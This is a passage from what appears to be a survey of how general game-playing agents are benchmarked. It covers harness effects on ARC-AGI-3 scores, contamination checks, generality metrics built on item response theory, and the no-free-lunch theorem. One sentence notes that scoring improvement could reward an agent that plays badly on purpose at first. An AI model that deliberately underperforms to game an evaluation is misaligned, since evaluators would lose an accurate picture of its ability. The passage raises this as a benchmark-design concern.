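| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

On the standard harness, the effort setting alone changes the score by 45 points. With the adapter, effort hardly matters, and even the lowest setting beats the best standard result. Extra spending does not explain the difference, because the best adapter run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run $26,000. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so differences of a point or two between settings mean little.

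The choice of harness can also change which model leads. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent on the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. A table of each model's best published score, regardless of harness, would put Gemini well above Fable 5.2's standard result, although Gemini is 31 points behind on the standard harness.

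ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and that a shared interface allows direct comparison. But the same interface can suit some models better than others. ARC Prize also aims to test people and machines under the same procedure. People remember their earlier reasoning without having to write it down, so the adapter is closer to the human test in that respect.

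Other harnesses give the model tools that the human players didn't have. In one called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and it built a maze solver for a game with guards. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### What the model already knows

A language model's training data may include walkthroughs of the games in a test, so a good result may come partly from recall. Researchers can check for this by asking the model about details it has not seen during the test, such as the layout of a later level. Correct answers suggest that the game was in the training data, but wrong answers don't rule it out. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMGame-Bench, a suite of six games, screens for such contamination.

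Fujinuma and colleagues pair famous games with similar but less documented ones: Super Mario Brothers with SuperTux, Pokémon with Tuxemon, and Mario Kart 64 with SuperTuxKart. If a model does much better on the famous game of a pair, recall is a plausible reason. The comparison is difficult because the suite measures completion times against human world records. Players have been improving the Mario records for decades, so a record in a lesser-known game may be easier to approach. The agents came closest to a record in SuperTux, where they took 18 per cent longer, but that could reflect either a good performance or a weak record.

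Researchers can also give agents an example to work from, which can help some agents and hold back others. Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven agents a slow but successful run of a level and 200 attempts to improve it. All seven finished within 12 per cent of the original time. Six of them also tried the level without the example. Five found routes about four to five times faster than their own improved versions, while the sixth, GLM 5.2, reached the goal only with the example.

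ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. Under its policy, a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private set has leaked. That makes sense when the public tasks are easier, as in ARC-AGI-1. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so models should already score higher on the semi-private ones, and a leak would widen the gap. This difference in difficulty also means that results on the 25 public games, such as those in *Schema*, are not directly comparable with the leaderboard.

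### What two results must have in common

For readers to compare two results, both reports need to state:

- which games and levels the agents played, how many times, and whether developers could see them beforehand
- the computing budget for each action, and the computer if the limit is in milliseconds
- whether the agent had a simulator, and whether the game or simulator added noise
- whether the game waited for the agent, and the limits on actions and game time
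- what the agent knew about the rules, how it saw the game and how it chose actions
- what the harness remembered, which tools it offered and how much reasoning it allowed
- any evidence that the model already knew the games
- the scoring formula and the source of any human baseline

Reports can be alike on many of these points and still measure different things. GameWorld and AI GameStore both pause the game and give scores as percentages, and the best model reached 41.9 per cent on GameWorld and 8.5 per cent on AI GameStore. But GameWorld measures progress towards a fixed target, while AI GameStore reports a share of the median human score, so these figures don't show which suite is harder.

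When researchers can't match a condition across agents, they can measure its effect by running the same agent under each version of it. They would need to do this for every agent they compare, because the effect varies by agent. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter added about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's.

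## Can generality be measured apart from average ability?

Suppose two agents play the same ten games. The even agent wins half its plays of every game. The narrow agent wins every play of five games and never wins the other five. Both average a 50 per cent win rate. If nobody else enters, they also tie on ranking points, because each comes first in five games and second in five, for 215 points each. They also tie on the number of first places, which GVGAI uses to break ties.

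The variance of the win rates across the games does distinguish the two agents, since it is 0 for the even agent and 0.25, the highest possible value, for the narrow one. But low variance is a poor definition of generality, because an agent that loses every play of every game also has a variance of 0. Variance also doesn't depend on which five games the narrow agent wins. The agent is a specialist if it wins five shooters and loses equally easy puzzles, but if it wins the five easiest games, it may only lack the ability to win harder ones.

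### Weighting games by the length of their rules

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is the oldest of the proposals. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, adapted it into a test that someone could run. The original formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is an agent, μ is an environment such as a game, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could run. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.

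Nobody can calculate this sum, because no method finds the shortest program for every environment. The formula also ignores how long an agent takes to choose its actions. Schaul and colleagues therefore limit the test to games written in a description language. They replace K with the length of a game's description plus the logarithm of its running time, and give the agent a fixed amount of time. The tester draws games at random, with shorter ones more likely, and averages the results. The estimate becomes more accurate as the test runs longer.

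The result is still an average. Suppose the descriptions of the ten games are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 bits, which is unrealistically short but makes the arithmetic easy. The five games with the shortest descriptions then have 97 per cent of the weight. The narrow agent scores 97 per cent if it wins those five and 3 per cent if it wins the other five, while the even agent scores 50 per cent either way. The score depends on which games an agent wins and does not measure how evenly it succeeds.

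It also depends on the language used to describe the games. Schaul and colleagues note that tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of the International General Game Playing Competition but six lines in Ludi, a language made for board games. A language that suits board games gives them short descriptions and therefore most of the weight. In the example, a language that reversed the order of the ten lengths would swap the narrow agent's 97 and 3 per cent, even though the agent played no differently. Schaul and colleagues accept that every such language has a bias. They would like one that is compact, can express many kinds of game and produces mostly games that reward skill, but they expect these aims to conflict.

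They also defend giving simple games more weight, arguing that complex games still count for a lot together because there are far more of them, and that one may doubt the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who can't tie a shoelace. Perez and colleagues cite the weighting idea in their report on the 2014 GVGAI contest, although the contest gave every game the same weight. They also suggest that playing unseen games approximates general intelligence.

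### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Examiners use item response theory to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, applied it to Atari and GVGAI results, with agents as the students and games as the questions. In their model, the probability that an agent succeeds at a game is

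1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the game's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share a scale, so an agent has a 50 per cent chance at a game whose difficulty equals its ability.

Discrimination describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In a game with a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 2, an agent with an ability of 2 succeeds 12 per cent of the time and one with an ability of 4 succeeds 88 per cent of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, the figures are 38 and 62 per cent. Unlike information gain, discrimination can be negative, which means that more able agents succeed less often.

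Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known in advance. The fitting program starts with a guess at the abilities, such as each agent's number of successes. It finds the difficulties and discriminations that best fit that guess, uses them to improve the ability estimates, and repeats the two steps until the model fits well enough.

For Atari, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo collected published results for about 40 learning methods on 49 games, and counted a score at or above the human level as a success. For GVGAI, they used the results of 23 agents on 49 games, treating each game's five levels as separate tests. An agent succeeded on a level if it won at least three of its five attempts. The model can't use a test on which every agent gets the same result, and removing those tests left 41 Atari games and 154 of the 245 GVGAI levels.

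Four Atari games and six GVGAI levels had negative discrimination. One of the Atari games was Tennis, where an agent can avoid losing points by never serving, so a simple agent that doesn't really play may outscore a better one that tries. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that a game with negative discrimination may be badly designed, or it may be the only one of its kind in the suite. In the second case, removing it would make the agents look more general, so adding similar games would be a better test.

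Some of the estimates are not believable. One level of Wait for Breakfast has a discrimination of 123 and a difficulty of 0.68, so an agent with an ability of 0.66 should succeed about 8 per cent of the time and one with 0.70 about 92 per cent. Results from 23 agents cannot support such precision. Two other levels have a difficulty of 84.5, while the agents' abilities range only from about −3 to 3. These levels' discrimination is so low that the model gives every agent a 3 or 4 per cent chance, so the estimates show only that hardly any agent succeeded. A later paper that Hernández-Orallo co-wrote suggests using far more than 200 agents for this kind of model.

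### Generality as a fourth number

The standard model gives two numbers for each game but only one for each agent. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo added a second number for each agent, its generality.

A graph of an agent's success against game difficulty typically starts high and falls as the games get harder. The curve falls at a higher difficulty for a more able agent and more steeply for a more general one, because a general agent succeeds at nearly everything up to its limit and at almost nothing beyond. An agent that sometimes fails easy games and sometimes wins hard ones has a flatter curve. A pocket calculator is general in this sense because it can multiply any two numbers that fit on its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general.

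To measure generality, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo group the games by difficulty, calculate the variance of an agent's results within each group, and add up the variances. Generality is 1 divided by that sum. Failing all the hard games doesn't lower an agent's generality, but winning some games and losing others of the same difficulty does.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compared generality with regularity, which is 1 divided by the variance over all the games. Ability had a strong negative correlation with regularity, at −0.68 for Atari and −0.84 for GVGAI. This follows partly from the definition, because an agent that loses every game is perfectly regular and becomes less regular when it starts to win. Ability had almost no correlation with generality, at −0.16 and −0.03. They conclude that progress on the two suites did not come from a significant loss of generality.

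The evidence for that conclusion is thin. With 23 agents, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.2. Grouping the games into bins of ten or more also leaves only three or four points on a curve for the Atari games.

AIJim, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, had high generality but low regularity, so its failures were mostly on the harder levels. NovTea, a planning method tuned for GVGAI, had high regularity but fairly low generality.

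### The 2021 metric

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a different calculation that needs no statistical model and works for a single agent. It starts from the same curve, with ψ(h) as the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty h. The agent's capability Ψ is the area under the curve:

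Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The spread S measures how far the successes are from being packed into the easy end:

S² = 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²

Generality is 1/S. If an agent always succeeds up to difficulty 5 and never beyond it, Ψ is 5, the integral of h ψ(h) is 12.5, and S² is 2 × 12.5 − 25, or 0, so its generality is infinite. Two agents of this kind are easy to compare, because the more capable one solves every task the other solves.

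To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised version. If the hardest task has difficulty q, it depends on

r = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

Normalised generality is the square root of the absolute value of r, with the same sign as r. It is 1 for an agent that succeeds only at the easiest tasks, 0 for one that does equally well at every difficulty, and −1 for one that succeeds only at the hardest.

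The table shows both calculations for four invented agents. The suite has 20 games, a shooter and a puzzle at each of ten levels of difficulty, and every agent has an average win rate of 50 per cent.

| Agent | Variance over all games | Generality from variance within each level | Normalised generality (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins half its plays of every game | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Wins only the easier half | 0.25 | Infinite | 1 |
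| Wins only the harder half | 0.25 | Infinite | −1 |
| Wins every shooter and no puzzle | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |

The variance calculation identifies the shooter specialist but gives infinite generality to an agent that loses all the easy games. The 2021 metric corrects that fault, but it doesn't distinguish the specialist from the agent that wins half its plays in every game. Averages and ranking points also failed to separate those two agents.

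Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could reply that neither agent deserves a high value, because each loses half its plays of the easiest games. That fits their definition, under which a fully general agent handles every task up to some level of difficulty. But even with the 2021 metric, a developer needs an agent's results for each kind of game to know whether it neglects one.

The definition does identify some specialists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people and 12 programs on letter series, where the task is to predict a letter or fill in a missing one. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions were among the most capable but had lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series that fit the pattern while missing simpler ones without it.

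### Where the difficulty comes from

Both calculations require a difficulty value for each game. For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used a measure that combines the length of the shortest program for a series with that program's running time. For a memory test on rats, they used the number of smells the rats had to remember. Neither measure depends on who takes the test.

Video games have no accepted measure of this kind. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo doubt that the size of a game or its number of characters would help much, and Bontrager's attempt to predict GVGAI results from 14 features supports them. The measure should reflect how much knowledge and computation it takes to win. The length of the rules does not, since Go is a hard game whose rules fit in a few lines.

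Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore based each game's difficulty on other agents' results. For GVGAI, they turned each game into several tests, such as whether an agent reached a given rank or better in that game, and treated tests for higher ranks as more difficult. In one analysis of Atari, a game's difficulty was the share of agents that scored below the human.

If difficulty is the share of agents that fail, the agents' average generality is nearly fixed in advance. At a difficulty of 30 per cent, 70 per cent of the agents must succeed. As long as the suite covers every difficulty, the average agent's success falls in a straight line from 100 per cent to 0, whatever the games and agents are like. A straight line has a normalised generality of 0.82. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report means of 0.78 for the GVGAI agents and 0.83 and 0.88 for Atari in two analyses. These values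 are so close to 0.82 that they are little evidence that the agents were general. Comparing agents on the same scale is more useful. Among the GVGAI agents, generality had almost no correlation with capability (0.02).

Difficulties based on results also change when the set of agents changes. Adding many copies of an odd agent that wins only hard games could make the other agents look like the exceptions. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest calculating the difficulties once, publishing them and using the same values for later agents. That makes scores comparable from year to year, although the scores still depend on the choice of the original agents.

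Researchers could also measure difficulty with a single reference agent whose strength they can adjust. A game's difficulty could be the number of simulations that sample MCTS needs to win half its plays. But Nelson's experiment suggests that this would leave many games without a difficulty value, because the agent's win rate stopped rising long before it had mastered most of them.

Generality can depend on how difficulty is measured, even when the measure does not depend on the agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that classify iris flowers, using two measures of how hard each flower is to classify. One counts how many of the ten most similar flowers belong to another species, and the other counts how many yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. The correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with the first measure and 0.11 with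 the second, and the most general program also changed. A generality value therefore means little unless the researchers also report how they measured difficulty.

### Is a portfolio agent general?

A portfolio agent holds several algorithms and picks one for each game. YOLOBOT, GVGAI's most successful agent, works this way. It won four single-player contests between 2015 and 2018 according to the list of winners by Perez-Liebana and colleagues, but three according to *Frontiers of GVGAI Planning* by Perez-Liebana and Gaina.

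At the start of a playthrough, YOLOBOT stands still while it uses its forward model to look for a complete sequence of winning moves. The search is best-first, meaning it always continues from the most promising position found so far. If YOLOBOT finds a winning sequence, it carries out the moves exactly. If the game turns out to involve chance, or the search takes too long, it switches to Monte Carlo tree search.

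This tree search has several additions. During a play, the agent learns to predict what events do and how objects move, and uses these predictions to decide which moves to examine first. It ignores moves that have the same effect as doing nothing. When a simulation ends in a loss, the agent goes back one move and tries up to four alternatives before recording the result.

Return42, another contest winner, also checks whether a game involves chance. In deterministic games it uses a path-finding algorithm to reach objects of interest, and in stochastic games it simulates random walks.

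The main argument for calling these agents general is that YOLOBOT won contests on several sets of hidden games, so its developers can't have written a separate method for each game. Its main choice of method depends on a property it can check in any game with a forward model. People also use different methods for a puzzle and a shooter, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

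The opposing argument is that the developers did the general thinking. They knew from the published games that it matters whether a game is deterministic or stochastic, and they chose a suitable algorithm for each type. Perez-Liebana and Gaina make a similar criticism of agents that extract features from a game to guide their search. Researchers naturally choose features that matter in the games they know, so the features suit some groups of games and "lack generality".

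In the extreme case, an agent would replay stored sequences of actions, as the Brute does, and have a winning sequence for every level of every published deterministic game. Blockhead, a similar case from philosophy, is an imaginary machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* raises the possibility that people would change their minds about how widely an agent's skill applies once they saw its algorithm.

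Testing on hidden games distinguishes YOLOBOT from the agent with stored solutions, without anyone having to examine how either works. It doesn't show whether YOLOBOT could handle games that suit neither of its methods. According to Perez-Liebana and Gaina, YOLOBOT does well on puzzles with short or medium-length solutions, and its win rate varied between 41.6 and 63.8 per cent on different sets of games. It played small arcade games better overall than its rivals, but still failed at about half of them.

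### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, would judge YOLOBOT by how efficiently it acquires new skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), his paper, defines intelligence as this efficiency over a range of tasks, taking into account the system's prior knowledge and experience. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any amount of it by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Chollet would call an agent general if it could use a little knowledge and experience to become skilled at many unfamiliar tasks.

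YOLOBOT earns some credit by this standard for the predictions it forms during play. But its developers chose its algorithms, and a contest result does not separate their contribution from the agent's own learning. Applying Chollet's definition strictly would require measuring how much the developers' knowledge of arcade games contributed to the result, and nobody has a practical way to do that for GVGAI agents. Under the definition, an agent that can already play every game well also gets little credit, even though many users would want such an agent.

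Measuring improvement directly could also reward an agent for playing badly on purpose at first, as Schaul and colleagues point out. They suggest letting each agent decide when to stop learning and start the real test, and counting only the test results. An agent that plans well without learning can start at once, while another can spend most of its time practising. This makes very different agents comparable, but the final score again measures skill after practice rather than how efficiently the agent acquired it.

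Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish actual generality, or what an agent can do now, from potential generality, or what it could learn to do. Their metric could in principle apply to both, but all their experiments measure actual generality. To measure potential generality, they would need to know how hard each skill is to learn, which depends on the help available and the skills an agent already has. GVGAI's planning track also measures mostly actual generality. Tests that record an agent's scores over repeated attempts at a new game come closer to Chollet's idea.

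### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem in 1997 showing that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, provided that they never check the same option twice. This seems to make it hopeless to look for a general agent.

Suppose each of two boxes, A and B, may or may not contain a prize. The four possible arrangements are a prize in both boxes, in A only, in B only, or in neither. An agent finds a prize on its first try in two of the four arrangements whether it opens A or B first, and no rule for choosing between them can do better.

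The result depends on giving every arrangement equal weight. If prizes turn up in A more often than in B, opening A first is better. More generally, the theorem applies when the set of problems includes, with equal weight, every version made by shuffling which option leads to which result.

Ashlock, Pérez-Liébana and Saunders (2017) argue in *General video game playing escapes the no free lunch theorem* that video games are an exception to the theorem. A rough count shows how far a suite of games is from meeting the theorem's condition. With five possible actions, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 moves. Shuffling their results at random would produce a game in which what happened in one sequence didn't help predict another. Writing down which sequences win such a game could take about 95 trillion bits, whereas the rules of Aliens take 37 lines. A game with short rules has regularities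 that an agent can use. For example, a step towards a door usually leaves the player closer to it, on every level and in many games.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo add that people designed these games for other people, who have limited time and memory, so extremely difficult problems are rare. Legg and Hutter's formula also avoids the theorem, because it gives simple environments more weight. *what are the no free lunch theorems* applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence, which needs to work well only in our universe, not in every possible one.

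Escaping the theorem means that one agent can be better than another on average over all video games, but it doesn't guarantee that any agent will be good at most of them. Perez-Liebana and Gaina ran 14 versions of three basic algorithms on 100 GVGAI games, and the average win rates ranged only from 16.3 to 26.0 per cent. They also observe that most improvements to an algorithm help in some games but make no difference or do harm in others.

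Limited computing time can explain some of these trade-offs without the theorem. Each agent in the experiment could call the forward model 900 times per step. Random search could use those calls to try about 90 sequences of ten moves, 30 of 30 moves or ten of 90 moves, and its average win rates were 24.3, 22.5 and 16.3 per cent respectively. Looking further ahead can reveal a distant reward, but it leaves the agent with fewer sequences to compare.
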